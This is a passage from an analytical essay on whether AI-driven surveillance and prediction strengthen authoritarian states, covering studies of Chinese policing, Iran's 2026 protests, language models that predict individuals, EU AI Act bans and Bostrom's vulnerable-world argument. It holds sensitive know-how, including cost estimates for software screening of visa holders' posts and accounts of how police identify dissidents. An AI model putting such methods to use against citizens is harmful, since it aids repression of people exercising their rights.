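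There is little evidence that false positives provoke a backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", in which a state tightens control until people revolt and then abruptly loosens it. Their main case is China's Covid policy, which the government relaxed on 7 December 2022 after protests in many cities. But lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods, so the protests were hardly a response to errors in picking out individuals. The red codes in Henan were deliberate abuse, not errors. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026, but the government survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that protests in China have persisted and grown despite heavy surveillance. That is evidence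 against total control, but it doesn't show that mistaken flags caused the protests.

People may also tolerate many errors that affect somebody else. When Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about screening travellers, they estimated that the public would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. Both are around ten times the rate in the million-person example. But Finns trust their police unusually highly, and a wrongly flagged passenger usually faces further checks rather than internment. A ruler who keeps the penalties mild, or hides the severe ones, might be able to make a lot of mistakes before many people objected.

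## Whether predictive surveillance strengthens rulers

A ruler who wants to stop opponents early has to know who they are, but fear gives people a reason to hide their opposition. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people act loyal in public while privately wanting change. The more a ruler punishes dissent, the less he can learn from what people say, and the more likely he is to repress the wrong people.

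Preference falsification misleads citizens about one another too. Suppose ten people want to protest. The first will go out alone, the second will join if one person is already there, the third if two are, and so on, so all ten end up in the street. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first protests alone. In both cases, all ten look equally loyal beforehand, so the ruler can't tell whether to expect one protester or ten. But if he knew who would go first, he could prevent the protest by detaining that person.

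Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler who can't identify radicals must rely on benefits for everyone, such as welfare. These won't win over committed radicals, but they may keep moderates from protesting. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper, and the ruler can spend less on everyone else. Better information for the ruler would then make citizens worse off. Xu accepts that more arrests might teach people to hide their views better, and therefore expects rulers to hide most of their repression.

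### A model of preventive repression

Digital technology also helps the opposition, since activists organise with the same phones that police track. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to model what happens when the technology helps both sides. The model is about preventive repression, meaning anything a government does to stop opponents before they can organise, such as monitoring, censorship and early arrests.

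The government chooses an amount of preventive effort, r, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it gets organised. If that fails, G(p) is the chance that the opposition brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

[1 − S(r)] G(p)

Each side also weighs the burden of its own effort, which better technology reduces for both. The two sides choose at the same time.

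Better technology makes both repression and organising against the government easier. The government represses more, both because repression is easier and because it expects more opposition. The opposition has a reason to organise more, because organising is easier. But it also expects more repression, which gives it a reason to organise less, since its work is more likely to be wasted. Dragu and Lupu prove that better technology always increases preventive repression and the chance of stopping the opposition early, but that it can raise or lower the chance that the government falls.

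As a simple example with made-up numbers, let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let effort reduce the government's payoff by r² and the opposition's by p².

| | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Only the government's cost halves | 33% | 33% | 22% |
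| Only the opposition's cost halves | 33% | 67% | 44% |

Prevention rises even in the last row, where the technology helps only the opposition and the government ends up in more danger. Dragu and Lupu infer that a government will block such a technology if it can.

The model also shows that judging surveillance by the protests that take place can be misleading. When both costs halve in the example, an organised opposition wins more often than before, so anyone who studied only organised oppositions would think the technology had weakened the government. Likewise, a fall in the number of protesters shot might mean that a government has become more humane, or that it now stops people before they can protest.

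These results are deduced from a model and depend mostly on its assumption that more preventive effort always makes the opposition less likely to organise. If wrongful arrests create enough new opponents, S(r) could start to fall, and the proof would no longer apply. The model does not require accurate predictions, so a crude tool that cheaply frightens or disrupts enough people would have the same effect as a precise one.

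### Spending and arrests in Chinese counties

Xu tested his theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the government built in phases. The first phase was mainly population databases, internet monitoring tools, and identity-card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

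About 40 of China's prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the counties of the two groups between 1994 and 2007. The comparison assumes that their spending would otherwise have moved in parallel. Public security spending, which covers police, prosecutors and courts, rose by 11.6% more in the early group. A second method, which controls for each county's spending the year before, gave an estimate of 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

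Welfare spending still grew in the early counties, but more slowly than in the others, and this shortfall was slightly larger than the gain in security spending. This fits the theory that rulers replace benefits with arrests, but the 40 early prefectures were not a random sample. The ministry gave them awards for excellent work, so they may have had unusually ambitious police. It is reassuring that their spending followed a similar path to that of the other prefectures before 2006, but Xu had only two years of data after that.

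The second phase is better evidence. It brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves between 2008 and 2012, and Xu found no sign that places with more past political arrests were more likely to be chosen. In a US government commission's database, the average county had 0.13 political prisoners a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. That is only about 60 more known prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though many cases probably never reach the database. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

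By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. His data can't distinguish between these two explanations, which would be nearly opposite outcomes for a ruler.

The study gives fairly good evidence that surveillance changed what local governments did. It doesn't show that protests became rarer, or that the people arrested were the radicals in Xu's theory. Twice as many prisoners could mean that governments identified radicals more accurately, or just that they arrested a broader range of people.

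The welfare half of the theory also has a problem, because Chinese officials have used welfare for security purposes. China Books Review's *Buying time* describes research by the political scientist Jennifer Pan on areas that used Dibao, an income benefit, this way. People there were no less likely to take part in collective action, and there were more protests about welfare. If benefits were not preventing unrest, a county lost little when it slowed their growth.

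### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues came closer to asking whether surveillance works. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher, purchases in the next quarter were 0.2 standard deviations higher. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

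It is harder to find out whether the software reduced later unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again. They tested whether weather that usually leads to more protests had less effect in prefectures whose police already owned more of the software.

The effect of weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more AI, and less than half as large where they had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. Police forces with the software also hired fewer people a year later, with a larger share in desk jobs, which suggests they were using it.

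The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Most of the events were demands and threats reported in the news, and only a quarter were protests, but the results were similar for each kind.

The study makes a good case that unrest causes police to buy facial recognition software, but a weaker one that these purchases reduce unrest, because weather is close to random and the amount of software a police force owns is not. The comparison with hospitals and schools makes it less likely that the drop in unrest only reflects how well a city is run. It can't rule out that police who buy a lot of facial recognition also do other things to prevent protest, such as sending more people to watch the neighbourhood.

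Xu studied the Golden Shield, which mostly tracks people the police have already listed, and Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, which identifies people. Neither study measured prediction itself, so both could be right even if no Chinese police force could forecast who will become a dissident.

### Cameras, wardens and exports

Newer research supports the finding that cameras do little on their own. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots and possibly a few more between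 200 and 400 metres away, so some protesters may have moved nearby. The link with facial recognition is a correlation, and it has the same weakness as the earlier study because police choose where to buy the technology.

The system still relies on people. China's cities employ grid workers, neighbourhood wardens who visit households, settle disputes and report trouble. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more grid workers, while extra cameras had no such effect. Many neighbourhoods mark these workers out of ten each month, deducting one point for a missed patrol record and two to five for a complaint that turns into collective action.

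Wardens can cheat, as the officers in Xinjiang did when they faked their checks. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026), a Brown University summary of work by the sociologist Han Zhang, describes how cities now monitor these grid workers. They carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photos to prove that they are on patrol. Zhang and his team analyzed 51,611 government contracts and found significantly fewer protests in cities that monitored their workers this way.

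If that result holds up, digital surveillance may strengthen rulers partly by letting them check that officials did their rounds, which is useful even if the software can't identify dissidents. It also suggests another explanation for the facial-recognition results, because a city that buys facial recognition may well also buy systems for monitoring officials.

There is much less evidence about countries that import Chinese systems. Beraja and colleagues found that a facial-recognition company became about three times as likely to start exporting after police in a restive area gave it a contract, but this isn't evidence about protest in the countries that buy. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that importing governments will watch people better than before but won't match China, because they lack the Communist Party's organisation. The Chinese evidence on grid workers makes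 this plausible. Testing it would require a study of protest in importing countries before and after the equipment arrived.

### Control without accuracy

A state may not need to know who its opponents are if they believe it does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch any inmate at any moment. Inmates who can't tell when the guard is looking have to behave all the time. Similarly, people who think an algorithm scans every message may censor themselves even if none does.

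*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) tested this chilling effect on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Each student read about a campus issue that involved digital surveillance, surveillance by people, or no surveillance. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or to protest. They also lowered students' estimates of how many others would join a protest, which seems to explain much of the drop in their own willingness to protest.

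Human informers reduced students' trust in other people and their belief that the regime was legitimate, while digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no significant effect on that belief. Software therefore offers a ruler similar deterrence with less resentment. East Germany's secret police needed over 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers, and people hated being spied on by friends and colleagues.

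A student who has just read about surveillance has a good reason not to tell a researcher that he would protest. Some of the measured effect may therefore be preference falsification, with students hiding their intentions on the questionnaire. This would still show that surveillance silences people, but it would be weaker evidence that it keeps them from protesting.

Xu also used a national survey that was under way when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased sharply afterwards, and people interviewed after the explosions felt less secure about speaking freely and petitioning the government. The disaster itself could have caused this change. Xu raises that possibility for a fall in the regime's legitimacy, but it also applies to the answers about speech and petitioning.

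Fear of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first, but the effect later shrank, and strengthening the surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to being watched and revised their estimates of the risk. Everyday compliance differs from staying away from a protest, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance keeps people obedient indefinitely.

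Guo found that many Chinese respondents saw surveillance as a remote concern that was unlikely to affect them. About 46% had no interest in petitions or protests, so their silence is weak evidence of whether cameras deter dissent. A chilling effect would matter most among the minority who might otherwise act, and surveys in China have particular trouble getting honest answers from them.

A ruler also faces a conflict between frightening people and keeping their approval. Surveillance deters protest only if people know about it. But *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found in survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents that people supported surveillance less once they learned that the state meant to use it for control. The government usually responds by emphasizing other uses. In Guo's experiment, a message about cameras helping to care for children and the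 elderly raised support for surveillance by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

The most far-reaching claim about chilling effects is that surveillance will hinder changes in social attitudes, not only protests. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* points out that same-sex relationships were once illegal in many places, and that attitudes changed partly because some people broke the law and others saw that no harm came of it. It argues that perfect enforcement would have prevented this change. The historical argument is persuasive, but the claim about AI surveillance is a forecast that no study of students or survey respondents could confirm.

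### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

Belief in an all-seeing state was not enough to keep China quiet in late 2022. Health codes had controlled people's movements for nearly three years, and their misuse in Henan was public knowledge. Yet in October a protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator". In November people in many cities protested against the Covid lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper that contained no words to censor.

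The lockdowns had probably weakened the main source of deterrence in Xu's experiment. People locked into the same building for weeks know that their neighbours share their grievance, whereas they would have to guess about an ordinary political one. Surveillance that picks out unusual individuals is also of little use when nearly everyone has the same grievance.

The government gave way on policy in December, when the economy was also under strain, but it kept its hold on power and detained or put pressure on some of the protesters. The protests don't show that surveillance had been useless because, as Dragu and Lupu's model implies, people can see the protests it failed to prevent but can't count the ones it stopped.

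Iran's government relied far more on force. It had installed cameras to enforce its headscarf rule after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, security forces and foreign militias put them down with live ammunition. Their estimate of more than 30,000 dead is at the high end, and the toll was still in dispute six months later (Novak, 2026, *Six Months After Iran’s January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*).

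The uprising is a poor test of prediction, because software that detects bare heads isn't designed to forecast protests. The cameras failed even to enforce head covering, since women could see that the state couldn't punish everyone it caught on film.

Iran's police kept looking for protesters long after the January protests ended, even during a war in which Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By September the police chief put the number of arrests at 6,000 (Anadolu Agency, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026). In November the judiciary announced the execution of three men over the protests in Karaj, and a rights group counted at least 121 death sentences (Rad, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*, 2026). Surveillance is likely to be more useful for finding protesters afterward than for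 preventing an uprising, because a protester caught on camera has already revealed a view he once had reason to hide, and the police only need to identify him.

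## How more capable AI could shift power between states and citizens

More capable AI might let a government find its opponents before they protest, or deal with them using fewer officials. Three separate changes could make this possible: better forecasts of what individuals will do, software that reads records at much lower cost than human analysts, and automated action on the results. Software for reading records is the most advanced of the three. Automated action works in a few settings, and forecasts of individuals lag well behind both.

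### Models that predict individuals

The best-known general model of human behaviour is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an open language model from Meta on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, keeping back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared.

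The size of the improvement is easy to misjudge, because the researchers measured it by negative log-likelihood:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person actually made, and N is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, and the older, specialised models scored 0.56. Undoing the logarithm gives e^(−0.44) = 0.64 and e^(−0.56) = 0.57, so Centaur typically assigned the right choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur was also given each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, whereas police trying to forecast someone's first robbery have no earlier robberies to use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether the model reveals anything about how people think, but a police force would care only about the predictions.

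Interviews produced better results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from a national survey of attitudes.

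| Basis for the guess | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because people don't always answer consistently. With all the information, the model's accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from that of guessing the most common answer to that ceiling. But participants also played games in which they could share real money or keep it, and the model's errors in predicting their choices were no smaller than if it had guessed the average choice for everyone. People's statements about themselves helped the model predict their other answers, but not their behavior when it could cost them money.

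A government would also struggle to collect such good data. Park's participants had volunteered, received $60 and had no reason to lie, unlike a dissident questioned by the police about his politics.

Later tests of "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person, were less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with what those people did in 19 new studies. On a scale where 100% means no error, the twins scored 74.8%. A model given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, and one given no information about the person scored 73.4%.

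All three scores are high because most people answer most questions in similar ways. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and analyzed the remainder. Across four datasets, language models explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average, and guessing the average for everybody was more accurate than the model in all four. In the one dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of that variation persisted, so the models missed much that could have been predicted.

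Most of these predictions came from older models than the one Park and colleagues used, so newer models may do better. On ten questions about support for policies, the model captured about a quarter of the lasting differences specific to each question, compared with less than 1% on 29 other questions. Political opinions may therefore be among the easier things to infer about a person, which would make them harder to hide.

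*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, Chiron, from Peking University. Chiron was trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, and anyone can download it, including police forces. Its tasks included predicting how acceptable someone finds tax cheating and which mental-health condition a Twitter user has. Across 29 areas, its predictions were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39% to 42% for three leading general-purpose models. Its lead was much smaller in four areas that the researchers left out of its prediction training, where it scored 39.1% and the best alternative scored 37.0%.

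Chiron also estimated traits such as anxiety from people's writing. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with the writers' own questionnaire scores, higher than the other models achieved. Suppose a security agency had a score that correlated equally well with hostility to the government, and that both the score and true hostility followed bell curves. If the agency picked the 1% of people with the highest scores, only about 8% of them would be among the most hostile 1%, compared with 1% if it picked people at random. Most hostile people also never act on their hostility.

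Security agencies want to find unusual people, who seem to be the hardest to model. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested older models on Facebook posts and found that the posts did not consistently improve predictions of personality. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait and often missed those at the extremes. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) found a similar pattern in a Dutch survey panel, with the worst predictions for rare or varied responses.

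Life outcomes have been hard to predict even from rich surveys. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) recently confirmed this for 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany and tripled the best earlier score for predicting which event would happen to someone and when. Language models may well be better at this than older methods, but the earlier score was low, so even three times that score may still be low.

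None of these tests covered crime or protest, and predictions of both would probably be less accurate. A survey question has a few possible answers, each of which many people choose, while robbery is rare. Whether someone joins a protest depends on how many others join, and that person's records don't contain this information.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that correctly predicted 84.3% of the time which of two groups would lean further towards an opinion, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. A government could use such a tool to predict which regions would resent a fuel tax, though not which people would protest, and then soften the tax or send more police.

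### Reading without analysts

A language model can help a security agency without predicting anything, because it can read what people have already written. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) points out that AI can now examine the content of communications and answer complicated questions about someone's movements, which used to require human analysts. When the FBI tracked alleged communists in the 1950s and 1960s, it had to rely on informants, paper index cards and letters it had opened.

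AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, according to *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article by the Australian think tank ASPI about its own research. The government is also supporting the development of Uyghur and Tibetan language models to monitor what people say in those languages. ASPI does not quantify AI's share of the censorship work, but AI is routinely used on real messages, which no one has shown for forecasts of individual dissent.

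The American plan to review the posts of student visa holders illustrates how much software could save. The State Department spoke of tens of thousands of students. Suppose there are 50,000, each with 500 posts, and that an analyst needs ten seconds per post, costs $50 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. Reading every post would take about 39 analysts a year and cost about $3.5 million. If software read the posts first, at about 100 tokens (word fragments) per post and $1 per million tokens, that step would cost $2,500. If it flagged 2% of the students and an analyst spent an hour on each, the analysts' work would cost another $50,000.

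| | Analysts read everything | Software reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst hours | 69,444 | 1,000 |
| Full-time analysts for a year | 39 | 0.6 |
| Cost of analysts | $3.47 million | $50,000 |
| Cost of software | – | $2,500 |

The prices and speeds are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the software cost twenty times as much, the total would still be under 3% of what the analysts cost. The share of students flagged matters more. If 20% were flagged instead of 2%, the analysts would need 10,000 hours.

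A government might not take the saving as money. If it kept all 39 analysts and gave them only flagged cases, it could cover about 3.5 million people instead of 50,000. Surveillance that was once worth the trouble only for suspects would then be affordable for whole professions or cities. (Computing power can still be a limit, as it was for the developers at Geedge.)

Software that reads posts cheaply can still misinterpret them, especially jokes and quotations. In the example, the hour of human checking protects a student whose post the software misunderstood. That hour also accounts for 95% of the remaining cost, so an agency that wants to save more will be tempted to cut it.

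### Acting without officials

Automated action is older than modern AI. Speed cameras already lead to fines with little human involvement, and China's health codes could stop someone at a station gate within minutes of an official's keystroke. Face recognition extends automated action to people who aren't carrying a phone or driving a car. Schneier on Security describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who was blacklisted for loans he could not repay after losing his job. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major intersection, and a large screen displayed his face, name and identity number and a message saying he was untrustworthy.

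Automation works best where a machine already controls access to something people need, such as passage through a barrier or money in a bank account. Detaining someone still takes police officers, though they can use software to identify whom to look for. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez's study of six state systems. One of them, Sfera, lets passengers pay on the Moscow metro with their faces. Police reportedly used it to identify people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before new ones.

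The only forecast in Moscow was that people who had protested before would protest again. A government may predict behavior better from such a simple record of past actions than from a sophisticated model or an elaborate profile of someone's character. When Ahn and colleagues predicted people's answers to a question from their earlier answers to the same question, they recovered 58% of the lasting differences specific to that question. The language model, which had not seen the earlier answers, recovered about 10%.

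Officials can also remain formally in charge while contributing very little to decisions. The study found that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify militants, let its users follow recommendations without significant review. Heavy reliance on automation was one of the most common problems in the six systems it examined. Six cases, chosen partly because enough information about them was available, can't establish how common the problem is elsewhere.

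### Does power shift to the state?

The argument that these changes favour governments over citizens has four premises:

1. States hold more data about citizens than citizens hold about the state or one another.
2. Prediction lets a state use those data to act before its opponents do.
3. Automation reduces the number of people who must cooperate with a ruler.
4. Opposition depends on organising early, while it is still small and easy to stop.
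5. So more capable AI shifts power from citizens to the state.

A state's data are rarely all in one place, which weakens the premise about data. Even in China's model cities, some agencies kept most of their blacklist records to themselves. Officials compete for budgets and promotions, and few want to give a rival records that could reveal their own failures. Language models should make it much easier to combine badly kept files, but they can't make an agency hand over its files. This fragmentation can protect citizens, but the study of six systems found that it can also make it harder to identify who is responsible for a decision, and therefore whom to sue.

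The premise about prediction is much more plausible if it means noticing opponents early than if it means forecasting which individuals will become opponents. On the evidence about Centaur, Chiron and digital twins, the forecasting version is wrong. A police force that can read every message in a new chat group does not need to forecast who will start organising, because it can watch them do it. People can respond by using encryption or meeting in person, though both make recruiting strangers slower.

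A ruler who depends on thousands of informers and clerks also depends on their willingness to cooperate. Someone in Xinjiang leaked the Aksu list of detainees, and officers there spared some villagers by faking checks. If software replaced such workers, fewer people would be in a position to leak documents out of conscience or spare a neighbour out of pity.

Automation changes whom a ruler depends on more than it reduces his dependence. He still needs engineers, data centre staff and police to make arrests. Each of the few people who control the system also becomes more dangerous to him. For example, a security chief with software that finds disloyal citizens can also use it to find disloyal ministers or to protect his own friends. Rulers usually guard against this by dividing such power between rival agencies, but that brings back the fragmentation that AI was supposed to overcome. AI companies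 may also refuse to help, though a government can use downloadable models instead.

The main objection to the premise about organising is that citizens can use AI too. A few activists with a language model can search thousands of leaked contracts, translate testimony or draft legal complaints, which once took a well-funded organisation. They don't need a large company's servers. The model of European opinion ran on a laptop and predicted the direction of group differences about as well as much larger commercial models. This help could matter more to a small group than to a ministry that already has analysts.

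A government still has an advantage over its opponents because it can punish people for using forbidden software, and they cannot punish it in return. Opponents also need to know whom they can trust, and AI helps little with that. In Dragu and Lupu's model, making work easier for both sides always increases preventive repression but does not always make the government safer. Some opposition, such as China's lockdown protests, needs little early organising.

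AI is likely to help a state against small groups that need months to recruit and plan, such as independent unions or networks of petitioners, because it lets the state read enough of what people write to find these groups while they are still weak. It should help much less against sudden anger that millions of people share. The shift in power toward the state will also be smaller where journalists and courts can find out what the state is doing.

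### The case for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the most serious reason for wanting a state to be able to identify dangerous people before they act. Bostrom calls a technology that destroys civilisation by default a "black ball". In one of his scenarios, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. The materials would be too common to restrict, so a society could survive only by catching these people while they prepare.

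To illustrate what this might require, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

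This system would rely on low-cost monitoring and quick action, and would not need to forecast anyone's character. False alarms would be less of a problem than in a search for dissidents, because an officer could check each one by looking at live video. If the software wrongly flagged one in 100 of the world's eight billion people every day, about 830,000 officers working eight-hour days could review the flags at five minutes each.

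Missed threats are a much bigger problem. If one person in a million were a threat, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. A system that stopped 99% of them would still miss 80, each of whom could destroy a city. Bostrom accepts that prevention would have to be extremely reliable, and it is hard to see how any government could test a system's reliability before having to rely on it.

Bostrom also writes that he says almost nothing about the downsides, but that this does not mean they are weak. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and instead identifies what protection against a black ball would require. The disagreement is therefore mostly about probabilities, because people may accept a large risk of tyranny to avoid a black ball they expect soon, but have no reason to if they doubt one is coming. Narrower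 measures also exist for many dangers. Bostrom notes that if a new biological weapon at first required specialist skills and a certain kind of laboratory, screening the people who apply to work there could reduce the risk for some years.

### Despotism, collapse and the narrow corridor

Critics worry most about authoritarian rule that nobody can end. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes a future in which AI as capable as humans concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. Such rule could last if citizens lost their bargaining power. Rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so strikes and mutinies could force concessions. These would be much less effective if machines did most of the work and fighting.

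No present government is close to this. China still needs neighbourhood wardens, and Iran's rulers needed men willing to shoot protesters. Even a fully automated state would have to settle who takes over when its leader dies, and better surveillance could make that struggle more violent, since the winner would control the system. The warning still matters because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Voters can remove a government that spies too much only if they can still organise against it.

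Limiting the state as much as possible would also be risky, according to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The paper applies the "narrow corridor" theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only while state and society are both strong and keep pace with each other. A state that becomes stronger than society is a "Despotic Leviathan", while one too weak to govern is an "Absent Leviathan", which leaves people at the mercy of whoever has weapons. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as examples of despotism, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of absence. It places the United States inside the corridor, leaning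 somewhat towards the state.

AI could upset the balance of power between a state and its citizens in either direction. Bullock and colleagues argue that it could give governments unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, but also that its rapid spread to other groups could make countries hard to govern. They want technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt. ARI's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a plainer summary of the same argument, notes that computers also enabled digital surveillance while giving people new tools for undermining governments.

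The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome, since it can attribute repression to AI strengthening the state and chaos to AI strengthening everyone else. It would predict more if it specified which uses of AI strengthen which side, and how fast. It does suggest asking whether the public's ability to check any new system is growing as quickly as the state's ability to use it. So far the answer is no for the Border Patrol's plate readers, because the agency can flag a car within hours of an unusual journey, while Alek Schott needed more than four years to get a jury's verdict on one stop.

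## Bans and court rulings

A safeguard against harmful prediction can succeed in three ways. It can stop officials from making a certain kind of prediction or from acting on it. It can change a system that stays in use, for example by removing nationality from a fraud score. Or it can reduce measured harm, such as the number of families an agency wrongly accuses, compared with an earlier period or a similar place without the safeguard.

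An announcement or a new rule is usually enough to confirm that a particular use has ended or a system has changed. Confirming that harm has fallen requires counting it before and after. If a police force drops its software but its officers keep stopping the same people on a hunch, the harm has not fallen.

### Social scoring in European law

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, has applied since 2 February 2025 and bans both social scoring and predicting crime from a profile. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain both bans with examples, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

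The ban on social scoring applies when all of these are true:

1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
2. It uses their social behaviour, or known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to worse treatment for some of them.
4. That treatment happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

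The ban covers companies as well as governments. It applies even when the score isn't the only reason for the treatment, so an agency can't avoid the ban by having an official approve each case if the score still plays an important part.

Under European law, an extra inspection counts as worse treatment. The law is therefore stricter than a test based only on whether an innocent person is worse off after an audit. A welfare agency may use information relevant to the benefit to choose whom to check, but not a spouse's nationality or whether the claimant has an internet connection. If a regulator investigates, the agency must show that its scoring is legitimate.

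In one of the Commission's examples, which closely follows the Dutch childcare scandal, low income and dual nationality count against parents. The Commission considers this prohibited because the data are unrelated and the treatment is disproportionate. The French benefits score is a harder case because income and employment are relevant to a benefit that depends on them, but claimants could still argue that home visits and bank checks are disproportionate.

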